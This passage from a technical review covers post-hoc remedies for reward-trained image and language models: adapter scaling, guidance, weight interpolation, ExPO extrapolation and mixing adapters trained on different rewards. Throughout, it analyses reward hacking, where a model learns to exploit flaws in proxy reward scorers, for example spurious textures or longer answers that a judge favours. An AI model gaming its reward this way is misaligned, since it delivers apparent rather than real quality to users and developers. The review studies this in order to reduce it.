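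On the PickScore-trained models, guidance gave the best trade-off on every measure. Scaling was competitive on FID but had low recall and a larger spectral distance, especially for SDXL. This suggests that scaling restored the look of the base model's pictures more than their variety. Moving the average style back towards the base model improves FID even if the pictures still resemble each other, but it does not improve spectral distance.

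Scaling tended to beat the KL penalty on models trained with the PickScore reward, but the KL penalty seemed to do better on models trained with the HPSv2 reward. Guidance still beat both on the HPSv2 models, but by a smaller margin.

Clark and colleagues also trained on HPSv2, but found scaling better than a KL penalty. Both results could be true, because the two groups measured different things. Clark and colleagues compared remedies by their scores on a reward the model had not trained on. Jena and colleagues plotted diversity against the training reward, so their curves show how much variety each method keeps at a given proxy reward, but not whether that reward reflects real improvement. Scaling could be good at reducing reward hacking and only moderately good at reducing diversity collapse.

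Jena and colleagues also used CLIP to score how well the images matched their prompts. Guidance did better than scaling overall for all four combinations, but scaling did slightly better on prompts that asked for photos, because guidance kept more of the fine-tuned model's cartoon-like style. CLIP was not the training reward, so these scores are some evidence on held-out quality, although PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP.

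In their human study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine pictures from guidance with sets from a DRaFT model that had no regularisation. Guidance won clearly on diversity and quality without losing alignment with the prompt. Participants never saw pictures from a scaled adapter, so the evidence comparing guidance with scaling comes only from automatic measures.

Guidance needs estimates from both models at every step, so it takes about twice as long as scaling the adapter, which adds no sampling time.

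Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, also used scaling to restore variety. Their training method sends the reward's gradient directly to one randomly chosen denoising step, without backpropagating through the others. They used it to train adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 animal prompts. When the reward was the aesthetic score, the model produced high-scoring pictures that were highly specific and less varied.

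They report that lowering the adapter scale mitigates this, and they show sample pictures at several scales. They don't measure diversity or held-out reward for the scaled models, and they still list reward hacking as a limitation of their method. Their result supports the claim that scaling restores some variety, but it doesn't show that scaling reduces reward less than other remedies do.

### Why the timing of the adapter matters

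Scaling weakens the adapter equally at every denoising step, although the steps do different jobs. Jena and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that generates numbers instead of images, with the numbers clustered around −1 and 1. Adding noise moves the centres of the two clusters closer together and spreads out the numbers around them.

Suppose enough noise has been added to put the centres at −0.1 and 0.1, with a spread of about 1 around each. The clusters overlap almost completely, so a point could still end up in either one. When the centres are at −0.9 and 0.9 and the spread is about 0.44, nearly every point clearly belongs to one cluster, and the remaining steps only adjust its position within that cluster.

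If image generation works the same way, the early steps determine the composition, and an adapter that pushes every image towards the same composition does so in those steps. Reducing s enough to prevent this would also weaken the style the adapter adds in later steps. Guidance avoids weakening the style by limiting the adapter only in the early steps.

DRaFT-1's training method is another reason to distrust its adapter early in sampling. It uses only the gradient from the last step, so it doesn't correct what the adapter does at earlier steps. Dou and colleagues found that training on the last step alone became unstable after a while and harmed the images' content, which they attribute to the adapter generalising poorly to earlier steps.

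However, Clark and colleagues found that much of the adapter's benefit also comes from the early steps, so using the base model for those steps could remove some of the improvement as well as the collapse. As well as switching a DRaFT-1 adapter on partway through sampling, they tried running it for only the first 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 steps. The sample pictures showed that applying the adapter early helped, but these tests have no reward or diversity figures, so they don't show which effect is larger.

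Guidance also depends on the base model producing a composition that the fine-tuned model can improve. Jena and colleagues point out that this usually works for rewards that mainly change style. It may fail for rewards based on the number or placement of objects, because the base model may already have determined these incorrectly by the time the fine-tuned model takes over. This would explain why their method greatly improved quality but did little for prompt alignment.

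Some more recent work uses the opposite order. *V-GRPO* (2026) trains FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator, on four preference scorers. To reduce reward hacking during evaluation, it uses the trained model for the first 80% of the denoising steps and the base model for the rest (the last 10 of 50 steps). It takes this strategy from Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), who developed the MixGRPO training method for FLUX.

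The two orders probably address different failures. Starting with the base model protects the variety of compositions, and finishing with it should remove spurious textures and other fine details that a scorer wrongly rewards. Finishing with the base model may lower the reward only slightly. Li and colleagues trained a few denoising steps at a time, beginning with the earliest, and found that training only the early steps was still competitive with going on to train later ones. They concluded that the early steps contribute disproportionately to the gains.

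With an adapter, a user could get the same effect by setting s to 1 for the first 40 steps and 0 for the last 10. But scores from such a mixture don't measure the trained model alone, so a benchmark that reports only those scores can hide hacking that would appear if someone ran the trained model by itself.

### Mixing outputs instead of weights

Mixing the outputs of the two models in fixed proportions is closely related to changing the strength of a KL penalty. Take the earlier formula for the best solution under a penalty of strength β, π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where r is the proxy reward. Raise it to the power λ, raise the base probability to the power 1 − λ, and multiply the two:

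π₀(y)^(1−λ) · [π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)]^λ = π₀(y) · exp(λr(y)/β)

The right-hand side is the best solution for a penalty of strength β/λ. A mix with λ = 0.5 therefore has the same effect as retraining with twice the penalty.

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to diffusion models. Computing the mixture for finished images is intractable, so the method approximates it by mixing the two models' predictions at each denoising step. When both models add the same amount of noise at a step, the mixture is a weighted average of their predicted images for the next step.

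They trained SDXL with six penalty strengths, from 500 to 10,000, and used each model to imitate those trained with stronger penalties. For example, they set λ to 0.4 to imitate a penalty of 5,000 with a model trained at 2,000. Over the 15 possible pairs, the mean PickScore of the imitation differed from that of the model trained with the stronger penalty by 0.00036 on average and by 0.0011 at most.

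The average error was about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation, which was only 0.0014, and the largest was about three quarters. The approximation is good enough to narrow down the choice of penalty, though perhaps not to choose between two similar strengths.

*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) derives the same link between mixing and the KL penalty for models trained with reinforcement learning. It reports improvements over the fine-tuned models on human preference, composition, compressibility and text rendering.

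These results matter for adapters because scaling an adapter has nearly the same effect as mixing, with half the computation. The match is exact in the three-response example, where the logits change in proportion to s, so the probabilities at scale s are those of a mixture with λ = s. In a deep network the match is only approximate, and it gets worse as the update grows, because the outputs no longer change linearly with the weights.

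This justifies scaling better than the curvature argument does, because it explains the effect on outputs and Manujith and colleagues have tested the underlying idea. But it requires the model to have been trained with a KL penalty. Without one, the optimum is a single image for each prompt. Every other image has zero probability, and this remains true in any mixture with λ above 0. Scaling can still restore variety to real models trained without a penalty, because their training stops before they collapse completely.

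If scaling the adapter down works like a stronger KL penalty, it shares the penalty's weakness of treating images with spuriously high scores the same as images that deserve their high scores.

Manujith and colleagues also tried values of λ above 1, which imitate a weaker penalty than the one used in training. The images lost aesthetic quality and developed artefacts like those of reward hacking. Their theory doesn't guarantee a valid result in that range, so some of the damage may come from the approximation being inaccurate there.

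### Choosing a scale

The proxy reward is a poor way to choose the scale. If the bowl-shaped approximation holds, an adapter at scale s keeps a fraction 1 − (1 − s)² of its gain in proxy reward, which is 94% at a scale of 0.75 and 75% at a scale of 0.5. The proxy reward is still highest at s = 1, so a developer who relies on it alone will usually leave the adapter near full strength. If training stopped while the reward was still rising, it might be highest at a scale above 1.

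Developers therefore need a signal other than the proxy reward to choose the scale. They can generate images at several scales, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, using the same prompts and starting noise, and score them with a held-out reward. If the held-out reward peaks below 1 while the proxy reward keeps rising, the full-strength adapter has probably overfitted to the proxy. If both rewards are highest at 1, either the adapter has not yet overfitted or the held-out reward has the same flaws as the proxy.

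People should look at the images too, because the scorers Hong and colleagues tested were poor at spotting artefacts. A sweep that relied on similar scorers could result in a scale at which hands and faces are still distorted.

Variety needs to be measured separately from quality, because the best scale for variety may be lower. The sweep should include several values, since most of the change in the three-response example happened between 0.5 and 1. It also helps to choose the scale on one set of prompts and report results on another, because picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the benefit. Repeated selection on the same held-out reward gradually turns that reward into another proxy.

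No single scale will suit every prompt. For example, a user of Clark and colleagues' multi-reward model could lower the scale to keep a drawing simple and raise it again for other prompts.

A user can just as easily turn the scale back up, because the adapter file still contains the full learned update. The developer could add the scaled update to the base weights and release only the result, but anyone with the base model could subtract its weights to recover the update and enlarge it.

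## Moving reward-trained language models back towards their starting weights

Developers can also weaken the effect of reward training after it has finished, by moving a language model's weights part of the way back towards those of the base model. With an adapter, this means lowering s. With a fully fine-tuned model, a developer subtracts the base weights from the trained weights to get the update, then adds a fraction of that update to the base weights. Most experiments on language models used full fine-tuning, and their base model was usually a supervised checkpoint that could already follow instructions.

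### Imitating a stronger penalty

Manujith and colleagues adapted their mixing method for image generators from earlier work on language models. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer who has trained one model with a KL penalty can imitate models trained with stronger or weaker penalties. The method uses the same mixture, with λ again setting the trained model's share. It doesn't require the reward model because, at the optimum, a response's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the starting model equals the response's reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt.

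A language model writes one token at a time, so Liu and colleagues apply the mixture to each token. If h₀ and h are the two models' logits for the next token, they sample from

softmax[(1 − λ)h₀ + λh]

Mixing token by token is an approximation, because it makes the probabilities add up to 1 at every token instead of once for the whole response. Suppose the base model writes "Ax" 25% of the time, "Ay" 25% and "B" 50%, and training makes "Ax" nine times as likely relative to the other two. The trained model's probabilities are then 75%, 8.3% and 16.7%. An exact mixture with λ = 0.5 would give "Ax" a probability of 50%, while mixing token by token gives 51.8%.

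Mixing logits requires running both models, which doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. With an adapter, the two models share their frozen weights, which saves much of the extra memory but not the time.

### When scaling weights differs from mixing logits

Scaling weights and mixing logits give identical results in the three-response example, which has a single linear layer, but they can differ in a deep network. Suppose the exploit depends on two layers. The update to an earlier layer creates a new signal, and the update to the last layer converts that signal into the extra 8 on the exploit's logit. Scaling both updates by s weakens the signal and also weakens its conversion, so the logit rises by 8s² instead of 8s:

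| s or λ | Exploit's probability when mixing logits | Exploit's probability when scaling weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| 0.75 | 46.8% | 16.4% |
| 0.5 | 10.7% | 1.6% |

Scaling the weights removes this exploit much faster, but it would weaken a useful skill that depended on both layers just as fast.

Liu and colleagues tried mixing weights and mixing logits on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with public checkpoints from before and after preference training. They scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. Mixing weights worked and requires running only one model instead of two, but it performed worse than mixing logits. They did not compare how much reward hacking each method removes.

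### Tests with a separate judge

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues deliberately used a poor proxy reward. They trained the small language model T5-small to summarise news articles, with a reward of 0 for any summary between 40 and 50 units long and −1 for any other length. The model could earn the full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right point. They used a larger model, PaLM 2, to compare the summaries with those of the supervised checkpoint.

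As λ rose, the length reward rose and the win rate with PaLM 2 fell. Retraining the model with weaker and weaker penalties had the same effect. Moving back towards the base model therefore raised the win rate but lowered the proxy reward, and it had no clear advantage over training with a stronger penalty.

With a better reward, moving back did not always help. Liu and colleagues trained T5-Large to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model learned from human comparisons and a penalty strength of 0.1. PaLM 2 preferred the summaries when λ was above 1, which suggests that the penalty had been too strong. They also trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For that model, a λ below 1 was better. The right amount of scaling evidently depends on how far a particular run has moved the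 model from its starting weights.

Liu and colleagues describe using an adapter in only one of their experiments. They trained a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding new claims, using Sun and colleagues' adapter method. The reward came from a classifier trained to detect invented content. At λ = 0.011, the sample response contained invented claims, and at λ = 2 it was accurate and still read naturally. At λ = 5, the model copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent, which they regard as reward hacking.

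That result comes from sample responses, not a measured trade-off. It also relies on mixing logits, so it doesn't show the effect of rescaling the adapter itself.

### Merging and interpolation in WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) made interpolation towards the starting weights part of training in their method, Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies (*WARP*). It works with full weights instead of adapters. They tested it on Gemma 7B, using REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with a reward model trained on human preferences. Each round of training has three stages.

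The first stage changes the KL penalty. Instead of pulling the model towards the supervised checkpoint, the penalty pulls it towards a moving average of its own recent weights, called the anchor:

new anchor = (1 − μ) × old anchor + μ × current weights

With μ = 0.01, the anchor lags about 100 steps behind the model. The first run lasted 9,000 steps, and by the end the average retained almost nothing of the supervised checkpoint. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model moves more than how far it ends up from that checkpoint. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses a moving-average anchor in reinforcement learning for language models.

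In the second stage, Ramé and colleagues merge two or more models that they trained separately on the same prompts in different orders. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two updates and Ω is the angle between them, an equal merge adds this to the starting weights:

[sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω] × (δ₁ + δ₂)

They found that the updates were nearly perpendicular. At 90 degrees, the formula multiplies each update by about 0.71, which makes the merged update as long as each original. An ordinary average would multiply each by 0.5, so the merged update would point in the same direction but be only about 0.71 times as long. This explains why, in their experiments, ordinary averaging mainly lowered the divergence, while the formula raised the reward.

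The third stage moves the merged model back towards the weights that began the round. The scale, η, plays the same role as s. The model at η = 0.3 then starts the next round. Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds with two models in each.

### What the reward curves show

Ramé and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence from the supervised checkpoint. With no penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but the divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps and they stopped the run. With a fixed anchor, a penalty strength of 0.1 held the reward at about −0.62, and 0.01 held it at about −0.46. The moving anchor allowed higher rewards, and its reward was at least as high as the others' at every divergence.

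Moving the merged models back towards their starting point gave better curves than the training runs did. Training for longer and then choosing a smaller η also beat stopping earlier, even at low divergence. Part of this advantage comes from merging, which requires at least two full training runs. Merging more models, up to five, improved the curve further.

All these curves use the reward that the models were trained on. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model they had, so they had no stronger model to use as a control, like the gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' work. They say their reward model is accurate only near the supervised checkpoint and that a model can hack it further away. The curves therefore show a better trade-off on the proxy reward, and part of that improvement could be more efficient hacking.

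Some of that improvement could even occur with a reward that is entirely spurious. *EMA Policy Gradient* gives a standard approximation for a small update δ,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. Scaling δ by s multiplies this by s². If the reward changes in proportion to s, a scale of 0.3 keeps 30% of the gain at 9% of the divergence, whether the gain is real or not. In the three-response example, the update only promotes an exploit, yet a scale of 0.5 keeps 12% of the increase in its probability at 6% of the divergence.

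The approximation fails for large updates, and Ramé and colleagues found that divergence rose almost in proportion to η. They also prove that an interpolated model has at most η times the full model's divergence, assuming that the output probabilities change linearly with the weights. The bound can fail if the logits change linearly instead.

Suppose training had raised the exploit's logit by 24 instead of 8. Halving the update would still raise it by 12, leaving the exploit's probability at 99.7%. The divergence would be about 6.09 nats, compared with 6.13 at full strength, while the bound would allow only 3.06. A developer who scales down a heavily over-trained model may therefore see no improvement until the scale is very low.

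The best evidence on real quality comes from comparing the models' answers with those of two other models. Scores range from −1.5 to 1.5, and a positive score means that the judge preferred the Gemma model:

| Gemma 7B version | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public release 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
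| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first round improved on the single run, so at least some of the gain seems real. WARP also did better than the public release on all six benchmarks of maths, coding and general knowledge, scoring 66.8% against 55.6% on GSM8K. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of interpolation from the effects of merging or longer training.

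After the third round, the preference scores stopped rising, although the reward continued to improve slightly. This could be mild reward hacking in the wider sense, where the proxy rises while quality levels off, but the differences between the last three rounds are small enough to be noise.

### Recovering abilities lost in preference training

Preference training can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure, an effect called the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless by repeatedly sampling several responses to each prompt, keeping the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning on it. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Performance on common-sense questions improved at first and then declined.

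They compared several ways of keeping these abilities, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and training a low-rank adapter instead of the full model. They also tried averaging the weights from before and after preference training, which is the same as scaling the update. All the methods reduced the forgetting but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others, and they reached a similar conclusion when they compared it with a KL penalty in PPO.

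This is a point in favour of scaling over low rank, although a single adapter comparison with one small model can't settle the matter. A developer could also use both by training a low-rank adapter and then scaling it.

Lin and colleagues found that the effect of averaging depended on the layer, and that averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the other abilities. They then divided the model into parts and gave each part its own ratio, which improved the trade-off further. An adapter equivalent would use a different s for each group of layers. However, Lin and colleagues chose the ratios to maximise the reward at a given average ratio, so with a flawed reward this search could favour the layers that carry the exploit.

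Liu and colleagues found a large alignment tax in Zephyr-7B. Their MT-Bench results suggested that λ = 0.5 would perform nearly as well as the original, so they retrained the model with twice the penalty:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | GSM8K (maths) | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised checkpoint | 36.5% | 43.6% | Not given |
| Original DPO model | 12.7% | 57.5% | 7.37 |
| DPO with twice the penalty | 30.0% | 54.7% | 7.23 |

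The stronger penalty recovered most of the lost maths ability while losing little of the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

Like the earlier studies of forgetting, these results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking. Scaling may well restore old abilities better than it removes an exploit, because the base model already has those abilities, whereas an exploit can survive at a reduced scale.

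### Extrapolating beyond the trained model

If a run stopped too early, or its penalty was too strong, a developer may do better by making the update larger. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, call this method ExPO:

new weights = trained weights + α × (trained weights − base weights)

This is the same as setting s to 1 + α. They argue that if quality is still improving along the update direction when training ends, a small further step in that direction should improve it again.

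They applied ExPO to twelve public chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, using complete checkpoints. For each model, they tried α from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose the value that scored best with a reward model not used in training. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers.

GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, so AlpacaEval also reports a win rate that corrects for length. The average gain across the twelve models was 4.4 points before the correction and 2.1 after. For InternLM2-20B, the gain fell from 10.1 points to 2.4. About half of the average gain may therefore come from longer answers. Zheng and colleagues warn that extrapolation can amplify length bias and other spurious features that a model has learned.

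In another experiment, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on different amounts of preference data:

| Share of data used | Length-corrected win rate | After extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

After extrapolation, the model trained on 20% of the data beat the one trained on all of it. The gains were largest for models with little training, as one would expect if extrapolation makes up for a short run. But the gains did not shrink steadily as training increased, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the quality of the update's direction varies from run to run.

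Larger steps cause more problems. When Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card, the unmodified DPO model refused clearly. At λ = 10, the model still refused, but it ran words together and lost coherence. In their summarisation tests, mixtures also matched retrained models less closely as λ rose above 1.

Extrapolation is particularly risky when a model has already learned an exploit. In the three-response example, raising s from 1 to 1.5 would increase the exploit's probability from 87% to 99.7%.

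### Scaling a language model's adapter

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that scales a reward-trained language model's adapter and measures the result with a held-out reward. Two papers from 2026 come close.

*LARA* (2026) introduces an adapter that adds corrections to the signal passing between layers, and tests a multiplier on those corrections. As the multiplier rose from 0 to 1, perplexity on the training distribution (a measure of how well the model predicts text) moved from the base model's value to the trained model's. The multiplier therefore works as a control, but the experiment doesn't test whether using it reduces reward hacking. The paper also claims that a low-rank adapter has a fixed strength once training ends, but a user can rescale one in the same way.

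*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) multiplies trained low-rank adapters by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. For each adapter, it uses separate calibration data to estimate the risk that each scale makes the model worse. It then chooses the largest scale for which the upper confidence limit on that risk is at most 10%, both at that scale and at every smaller non-zero scale tested.

Of 24 adapters, 17 stayed at full strength, six were scaled to 0.75 and one to 0.5. The scaled models scored 8.0 points higher on average than the models they started from. Scaling reduced the observed regressions but did not meet the paper's risk standard in every case. Choosing a scale for each adapter was only 0.38 points better than using 0.75 for all of them (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.86), so choosing scales individually may have added nothing.

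## Mixing adapters trained on different rewards

A developer with two imperfect rewards can train a separate adapter on each, starting from the same base model, and then run the model with both:

W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two adapter scales, and each B already includes its training multiplier. Setting s₂ to 0 gives the ordinary scaling of a single adapter. People usually mix adapters to blend two styles or balance two goals without retraining. Mixing might also limit reward hacking if the adapters have learned different exploits, because the mix contains each exploit at reduced strength.

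### Averaging updates or averaging factors

The formula adds the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. A script can instead average the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiply the averages, which gives a different update:

¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each adapter's own update has a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5, so some of the apparent protection could come from this unintended drop in scale. The other two products, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, are cross-terms. In an adapter, A determines which inputs the update responds to and B determines how the output changes. B₁A₂ applies adapter 1's change in output to the inputs that adapter 2 responds to, a combination that neither run trained.

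Averaging B and A separately also makes the result depend on their signs, which are arbitrary because reversing the sign of every entry in both matrices leaves BA unchanged. If two runs learned the same update but with opposite signs in their factors, averaging the products would give that update, while averaging the factors would give zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the same general point about LoraHub, which multiplies weighted sums of factors.

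The difference between the two averages is exactly

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) − ¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

This is small if the factors are similar, as they should be for two nearby checkpoints from one run. It can be large for separate runs that started from different random values of A.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses both methods on rank-64 adapters for the image generator FLUX.2. In one merge, it averages the products from two separate runs exactly by placing the two B matrices side by side, each multiplied by ½, and stacking the two A matrices. The merged adapter has rank 128, so the paper doubles α from 128 to 256 to keep the multiplier at 2. It averages the factors instead when merging two checkpoints from the same run or a pair of adapters from separate PickScore runs.

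The earlier papers are less explicit about whether they combine the factors or their products. Clark and colleagues describe linear combinations of "LoRA parameters", and Prabhudesai and colleagues describe an average of "LoRA weights". Taken literally, both phrases mean the factors, though either could loosely refer to the products. In their formula, Dou and colleagues add their scaled adapters directly to the base weights, which only makes sense for the products.

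### Mixes of preference adapters

Clark and colleagues mixed an adapter trained on PickScore with one trained on HPSv2. They set each adapter's scale to 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and generated pictures from the same starting noise for every combination. The style changed smoothly with the scales, and the pictures from the mixed adapters were more saturated and detailed than the base model's.

The grid includes each adapter alone at every scale, so readers can compare a mix with each of its adapters at the same strength. But Clark and colleagues judged the results only by eye. Without a held-out score for each cell, readers can't tell whether adding the HPSv2 adapter to a half-strength PickScore adapter makes the pictures better or just more stylised.

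Dou and colleagues mixed adapters for the aesthetic score and HPSv2 and described the effect as more balanced. They also relied on sample pictures.

Clark and colleagues trained their multi-reward model jointly instead of mixing adapters. The rewards had gradients of very different sizes, so they weighted PickScore by 10, HPSv2 by 2 and the aesthetic score by 0.05, after trying a few settings and looking at samples. Each new set of weights needed another training run, whereas a developer with separate adapters can try new weights just by generating some images.

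### The half-and-half mix in AlignProp

Prabhudesai and colleagues measured a mix of two adapters, one that maximised the aesthetic score and one that maximised JPEG compressibility, as predicted by a CLIP model they had trained for the task.

| Model | Aesthetic score | Compressibility score | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressibility adapter | 5.32 | 8.32 | 6.82 |
| Half-and-half mix | 6.61 | 7.92 | 7.27 |
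| Aesthetic adapter | 7.13 | 5.57 | 6.35 |

The mix came second on each reward and first on their average. That average is arbitrary because the two scales are unrelated, but the mix still has the highest combined score whenever the aesthetic score gets between about 24% and 82% of the weight.

The mixed adapter also did better than a straight line between the two adapters' scores would predict. It kept 71% of the aesthetic adapter's lead on the aesthetic score and 85% of the compressibility adapter's lead on compressibility. These results roughly match the bowl-shaped approximation, in which moving halfway to the other adapter loses only a quarter of the lead.

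These figures are weak evidence about reward hacking, because both scores are training rewards. The aesthetic adapter scored only 7.13, compared with 8.94 for the training animals in the main AlignProp experiment, so it may not have been optimized enough to hack its reward badly. The table also doesn't include either adapter alone at half scale.

### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, give the general version of this idea, a year before WARP. They train one model per reward from a shared starting point, average the weights, and choose the proportions afterwards to suit the user. For this to work, the averaged model has to score at least as well on every reward as the same average of the separate models' scores:

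R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N)

Here θ₁ to θ_N are the trained weights, R_k is any one of the rewards, and the proportions λ add up to 1. The AlignProp mix meets this condition at the one point Prabhudesai and colleagues report. But the condition concerns proxy rewards, so a mix can satisfy it by preserving either real improvements or exploits.

Rame and colleagues tested the condition on LLaMA-7B, using PPO with adapters and a KL penalty. The tasks were summarising news and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a helpful assistant. For each task, they trained one adapter on each of two reward models, then mixed the adapters in varying proportions. The resulting trade-off curve between the two rewards lay above the straight line joining the two trained models.

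They compared these curves with the results of training on a weighted sum of the rewards, which needs a new run for every weighting. Their measure is the area between a curve and an ideal point, so lower is better:

| Task | Mixing two trained models | Training on weighted sums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Weighted-sum training did somewhat better on news, and mixing did very slightly better on Reddit, so neither method has a clear advantage. Mixing needed only two runs per task.

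One of their examples suggests how mixing could offset opposite faults. One news reward scored completeness, and the other scored faithfulness to the article. For a story about vigilante killings in Malawi, the completeness model included so much detail that it hit the length limit mid-sentence. The faithfulness model wrote one short, vague sentence that was hard to get wrong. A mix with 40% of the faithfulness model produced a complete sentence that still gave the number of deaths and the reaction of the UN and the US embassy.

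### Why mixing resembles training on a weighted sum

The similar curves have a simple explanation if each model reaches the best solution under a KL penalty of strength β, π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), for its own reward r. Mixing their log-probabilities in proportions λ and 1 − λ gives

π₀(y) · exp([λr₁(y) + (1 − λ)r₂(y)]/β)

up to a constant for each prompt. This is the best solution for the weighted average of the two rewards under the same penalty.

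Averaging weights only approximates this mixture. Rame and colleagues prove that averaging weights and averaging predictions give nearly the same result when the trained models are close together. In an image-captioning experiment, averaging predictions worked better.

By the formula, averaging two rewards weakens an exploit that works on only one of them. Suppose β is 0.1. If both rewards overrate an image by 0.4, their average does too, and the error makes the image about 55 times as likely relative to other images. If only one reward makes the error, an equal average overrates the image by 0.2, and the factor falls to about 7.

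Rame and colleagues argue that mixing reduces reward misspecification, the gap between the proxy reward and what the user wants. Their proof assumes that the user's preferences are a weighted average of the proxy rewards. This assumption fails if the proxies all overrate saturated colours, because every weighted average of them does too.

### Shared and separate exploits

The same argument applies to the updates themselves. Write each update as a shared part c plus a part of its own:

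u₁ = c + p₁ and u₂ = c + p₂

A half-and-half mix of two adapters is c + ½p₁ + ½p₂, where c is the part they share and p₁ and p₂ are the parts specific to each. The shared part stays at full strength, whether it consists of real improvements or of exploits that work on both rewards. The separate parts are halved, but the mix contains both. If an exploit's harm is proportional to its size, two exploits at half strength do as much harm as one at full strength. Mixing reduces the total harm only if harm grows faster than size, for example with its square.

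When the weights add up to 1, mixing also shrinks each adapter, and this shrinkage could explain the whole benefit of mixing. A fair test therefore has to include one adapter alone at the scale it has in the mix.

The three-response example can show the difference if it gains a fourth response, also with a base logit of −4. In one case, adapter 1 adds 8 to the third response's logit and adapter 2 adds 8 to the fourth's. In the other case, both adapters add 8 to the third. The table gives the total probability of the third and fourth responses, both of which are exploits:

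| Setting | Adapters with different exploits | Adapters with the same exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One adapter at full strength | 87% | 87% |
| Half-and-half mix | 19% | 87% |
| One adapter at half scale | 11% | 11% |

Mixing adapters that learned different exploits greatly reduces those exploits, but halving the scale of a single adapter reduces them more. Mixing has no effect when the adapters learned the same exploit.

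Mixing adapters keeps any useful change they share at full strength, while scaling a single adapter to half strength halves that change. Mixing can therefore improve the trade-off curve if the rewards have more in common in how they measure real quality than in their errors.

PickScore and HPSv2 are a doubtful pair by this standard because both started as the same CLIP model, OpenCLIP-H. They were trained on human ratings from different sources, which should give them some different biases. But if OpenCLIP-H barely detects a flaw such as an extra finger, both scorers may miss it. Training on PickScore also raised HPSv2 scores, so the adapters evidently share something, but the gain doesn't show whether they share an improvement or an error.

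Rame and colleagues' assistant experiment has a similar problem. They averaged four models, each trained on a different reward model, but three of those reward models were versions of the same network, DeBERTa-v3.

They also found that mixing had the largest advantage over weighted-sum training when the rewards were similar. In image generation, mixing did well with two aesthetic scorers and worse once they added a reward that tended to conflict with image quality. Their theoretical guarantee also weakens as the rewards' curvatures diverge. At equal weights, if each model leads the other by the same amount on its own reward, a mix loses at most about 3% of that lead when the curvatures differ by up to a factor of 2, and 17% when they differ by up to a factor of 10. This is a problem for limiting hacking, because similar rewards are also the most likely to share exploits.

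### Tests beyond the training rewards

Rame and colleagues scored the news summaries from their adapter experiment with a news-quality classifier and the perplexity of two other language models, none of which they had trained on. As they varied the mixing proportions, the scores moved between those of the two trained models. Mixing did no extra damage to the summaries, but these scores give no evidence that it did more than average the two models' faults.

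The captioning results were better. One model was trained on BLEU1 and another on ROUGE, which both measure how many words or phrases a caption shares with human captions. Mixes of the two scored higher than either model on other measures of this kind. However, all these measures use the same human captions, so a caption that copied their typical wording could score highly on every one without reading well.

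This experiment also comes closest to the control that the image papers lack. Moving each captioning model back towards its starting weights reached only a small part of the trade-off curve that mixing did, so mixing did more than shrink the updates. But the curve plotted the two training rewards, and the models used ordinary fine-tuning instead of adapters.

*MapReduce LoRA* (2025) tests adapters on a newer image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and reports results at several mixing ratios for reward pairs including this one. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement.

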